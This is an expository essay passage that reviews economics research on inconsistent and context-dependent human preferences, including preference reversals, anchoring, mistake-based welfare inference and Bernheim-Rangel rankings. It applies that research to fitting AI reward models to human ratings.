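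Random error can't explain this pattern. Suppose each student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and sometimes misreports that preference when choosing or pricing. The frequencies in the three experiments would then require p(1 − p) to be between 0.27 and 0.32, but it can never exceed 0.25. At p = 0.5, where it reaches that maximum, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, and they clearly weren't.

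Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the chances of winning matter more. Their paper *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

They also interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for real money and urged them to resolve the conflict. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the interviewer explained how someone could exploit them. The student above, for example, could buy A for 550 points, swap it for B, which he prefers, and sell B for 400, leaving him with neither A nor B and 150 fewer points. The other two students insisted that their original answers expressed how they felt.

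Most of these students evidently came to see the conflict as something to fix, though the interviewer pressed them hard. They could fix it by changing either the choice or the prices, so their willingness to revise doesn't show which was right. Developers face a similar problem if raters prefer one answer when comparing two side by side but grade the other higher when they see each alone.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

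In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) report the experiment with social security numbers mentioned earlier. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might really have to buy one.

| Last two digits | Average price for a trackball | Average price for a keyboard |
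|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 |
| Highest fifth of students | $26.18 | $55.64 |

The prices depended heavily on an irrelevant number, but over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball.

To rule out the possibility that the students didn't know what the products were like, Ariely and colleagues had people listen to an unpleasant noise. They then asked them whether they would hear it again for a certain sum, and what the lowest payment they would accept was. People who had first considered 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents wanted 40. The gap didn't shrink over nine rounds. Everyone wanted more for longer noises, and the proportional increase was similar whatever sum they had first considered.

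An auction didn't remove the effect either. Bids became more alike within each group, but groups that started from a dollar ended with much higher prices than groups that started from 10 cents. In another experiment, people considered 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different noises, in rising or falling order. By the third noise both groups had seen all three sums, but those who started at 90 cents still asked for 63 cents, compared with 45 for those who started at 10.

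Ariely and colleagues conclude that a person's first valuation is partly arbitrary and that later ones stay consistent with it. Consistency is therefore weak evidence of a settled preference. Someone who remembered every earlier choice and stuck to the pattern would never contradict themselves, even if the first choice had been an accident.

The experiments still leave room for many settled preferences. In one of them, people also ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as just missing a bus, and the sum they had first considered made no detectable difference to the ranking. So people may know how bad a noise is compared with other nuisances without having a price for it. This is somewhat reassuring about reward models, which learn from comparisons and not from prices. But choosing between a keyboard and $30 is also a comparison, and the irrelevant number would often reverse that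 choice. Comparisons seem most reliable when one option is better in an obvious respect, and least reliable when people have to trade off unlike things, such as comfort and accuracy. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports that people sometimes don't even know whether an experience is good or bad after trying a sample of it.

### Recovering preferences from identified mistakes

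Economists have argued for years about what to do with such findings, because they traditionally judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. Some try to work out what people would have chosen if they had not made mistakes.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose a three-step method for inferring preferences from mistaken choices. The researcher first makes a very weak assumption about what people want, such as more money, in order to infer their beliefs from their bets. The researcher then compares those beliefs with the facts and, if they are wrong, builds a theory of the mistake and uses it to interpret other choices.

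Suppose a fair coin has landed heads six times in a row, and a woman can bet on the next flip. If she bets correctly, she wins a dollar with probability 0.45 for tails or 0.55 for heads. If she bets on tails, she must think tails has more than a 55% chance, so she probably believes that tails is "due". Now suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she asks for the reverse. Each time, she asks for blueberries on the result she wrongly thinks more likely, so she must like them better. An observer who didn't know about her mistake couldn't tell from these requests which berry she prefers.

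This seems well suited to the medicine example. Developers could offer raters a small bet on which answer is correct. If raters bet on the confident answer A, they mistakenly believe it is correct. If they also reliably choose the correct answer when they know which one it is, developers can reasonably infer that they would want B.

Kőszegi and Rabin argue that the method respects people's own values because it derives those values from what they do. They don't claim that behaviour is enough by itself. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), they point out that someone who always shares when asked may enjoy sharing, or may make the same choices only out of guilt and be happier if nobody asked.

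### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the wider programme of removing mistakes from choices. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have explanations for the shell's effects, such as people paying more attention to whatever is prominent, but nobody has explained how the agent inside would form its consistent preferences.

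Their main example is Joe, who picks cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. To find out what Joe really prefers, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which matters more, he has no reason to pick either one, and he makes no error by following his inclination towards whichever is at the front. His choices then depend on the display just as Joe's do. He could adopt a fixed preference for consistency, but he would be inventing it rather than discovering one that Joe already had.

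Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, a household is mistaken if it pays more than it needs to for identical electricity, because price gives an objective ranking of the tariffs. They contrast this with an experiment in which people who had just received a mug wanted $7.12 to give it up, while people choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Nothing in the experiment indicates which valuation is wrong, although the difference looks irrational.

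They also warn that a formula's good fit to people's choices doesn't prove that those people made a mistake. People often choose between lotteries as if they misjudged the odds, even when the experimenter has just told them the odds and they could repeat them correctly. Similarly, if a model of raters fits better with a term for confident tone, that doesn't prove that the tone led them into a mistake.

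### Replies to the objection

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended parts of the programme. He suggested, among other things, measuring preferences in conditions that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues replied in *On the Econ within* (2016) that choosing and pricing both look unbiased, yet people rank Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets differently when choosing than when pricing.

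Hausman also argued that if Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets eating sweets, then he prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues reply that Joe may regret the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror, but would regret missing it if he were hungry in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which mood represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on his mood at the time.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* later defends the programme by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. On the structural view, economists can correct preferences by making them coherent, without assuming that a perfect reasoner inside the person has already formed them. This meets the complaint about psychology, but coherence alone is a weak guide to what the corrected preferences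 should be. Someone with conflicting valuations of a mug could become coherent by settling on $7.12, $3.12 or anything in between.

Some evidence suggests that people want this sort of help. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which principles of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them make choices between lotteries that could violate those principles. When people saw a conflict, many revised their choices to fit the principles. These people had a settled preference for being consistent, though they may have formed their preferences between the lotteries only while revising their choices.

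The two sides are closest on questions of fact. A rater who picks a false answer because they believe it makes much the same mistake as the household with the expensive tariff. A rater who wavers between a comforting answer and a blunt one is more like Joe. For cases like Joe's, Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice they call regularisation, which means adjusting inconsistent choices to fit a useful model without claiming to have found what the person really wanted. One could defend fitting a reward model to conflicting labels in the same way.

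### Ranking only where choices never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid the question of what lies behind choices. They rank one option above another only if, under every admissible condition, people never choose the second when the first is available. A condition is a feature of the choice, such as the wording of a question, that may affect what people pick but doesn't affect how good the options are.

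Suppose a rater sees three answers about the medicines. A is confident and wrong, B is correct and qualified, and C only advises the user to ask a pharmacist. Asking the rater which answer to show the user draws attention to the answers' attractions, while the other framing, asking which to leave out, draws attention to their faults. The table lists the answer the user would see, ignoring random errors.

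| Answers available | "Which should we show?" | "Which should we leave out?" | Ranking that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | None |
| A and C | A | C | None |
| B and C | B | B | B above C |
| A, B and C | A | B | |

B ranks above C because the rater never picks C when B is available, but A is unranked against both. A developer following this rule could rule out C when B was available, but would have no basis for choosing between A and B.

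A reward model would rank all three answers. Suppose the rater makes Boltzmann errors and picks the favoured answer in each pair 73% of the time. If half of the labels come from each framing, the fitted scores put B first, A second and C third. If 70% come from the first framing, A beats each of the others 59% of the time and ranks first. The order of A and B depends on how often the developer used each framing.

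Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rankings can never form a cycle. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. A rater offered all three could never pick A, because C is available and ranks above it, and could not pick B or C for the same reason. But the rater has to pick something, so the cycle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs must sometimes overrule a choice that somebody makes under an admissible condition.

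The rule is harder to apply to rating data because the proof requires choices from larger sets, whereas each label compares only two answers, and choices between pairs can form a cycle. Raters also make random errors, so every answer wins occasionally and the rule, taken literally, couldn't rank any of them. A developer would have to apply it to what raters usually pick.

The rule could also leave too many options unranked to be useful. If a keyboard's value to someone could be anywhere from $16 to $56, the rule doesn't settle whether that person is better off with the keyboard or with $30. Bouacida and Martin (2019) tested two similarly cautious criteria on existing data from laboratory and everyday choices, and found little ambiguity for most people. That is encouraging, but raters who judge AI outputs under deliberately varied framings might contradict themselves more often.

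### Who decides which conditions count

The results depend on which conditions the analyst admits. Bernheim and Rangel first separate features of the options from features of the choice by imagining that someone else makes the decision. A red car is still red if another person picks it, so colour is a feature of the car. The wording of a question to the rater is a feature of the choice, because it plays no part once a system picks the answer.

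Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to exclude choices in which people misunderstood their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right, and nobody concludes from this that they wanted to be hit. To justify excluding a choice, the analyst might cite a failed test of knowledge, the person's admission that they missed something, or findings about attention and memory. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that a person made while misunderstanding the options and that contradicts choices they made when they understood them.

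Excluding conditions can add rankings but cannot remove any. If a short quiz showed that raters answering the first question had not noticed that A gives no warning, the developer could drop that framing, and the remaining choices would rank B above C and C above A. But if the raters understood all three answers and weighed reassurance and caution differently under the two framings, Bernheim and Rangel's test would give no reason to exclude either framing.

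Asking raters which framing they trust more wouldn't settle the matter. Their answer would be another choice, made under its own conditions, and we would need a further reason to give it priority over the others. Bernheim and Rangel see no natural end to this regress.

In practice, developers decide which ratings count when they write the question, set the time limit and discard labels. Thoma (2020) describes humility about other people's interests as part of the appeal of traditional welfare economics. Each exclusion gives up some of that humility. Where people disagree about an exclusion, Bernheim and Rangel recommend comparing the conclusions with and without it. Developers could do the same by fitting a reward model to each version of the labels and publishing the rankings that differ.

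### Replacing preferences with standards

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that developers should stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons for acting, and a single score loses much of that content. Someone may value both honesty and kindness without a fixed rate of exchange between them. Preferences also change over time and conflict between contexts, so it is unclear what it would mean for a general-purpose assistant to match them.

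They would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and a system with a narrow task would follow the norms for that task. They still think fitting rewards to choices is useful in narrow settings where people are willing to put their values on one scale. They describe the paper as a broad critical review and research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one claim.

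For the medicines, such a standard might require an assistant to warn users about known interactions. Answer A would fail it no matter how many raters liked its tone, and nobody would have to work out whether users have a settled preference between reassurance and accuracy. Raters would judge whether an answer meets the standard, not which answer they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods confuse these two judgments.

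Raters who believe answer A would still pass it, as they would after any other change of question. The wording of a standard can also affect how people apply it, and the people who negotiate it may be as open to framing as anyone else. Standards help most when experts can check whether an answer meets them.

The best case for keeping preferences is that standards also rely on them. An agreement about how an assistant should behave has authority largely because the people affected accept it, and what they accept depends on what they want. A good assistant also has to find out what each user wants, since no general standard can settle how much detail or sympathy that user would like. Developers who ignored these preferences would be imposing their own.

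We can also respect someone's wishes when they aren't fixed in advance. Infante and colleagues mention Sugden's proposal to value people's opportunities to choose, whatever lies behind their choices. People who know that their choices vary with context may still want others to respect those choices. An assistant could follow this idea by offering a user both a brief answer and a detailed one, as long as both included the warning about the medicines.
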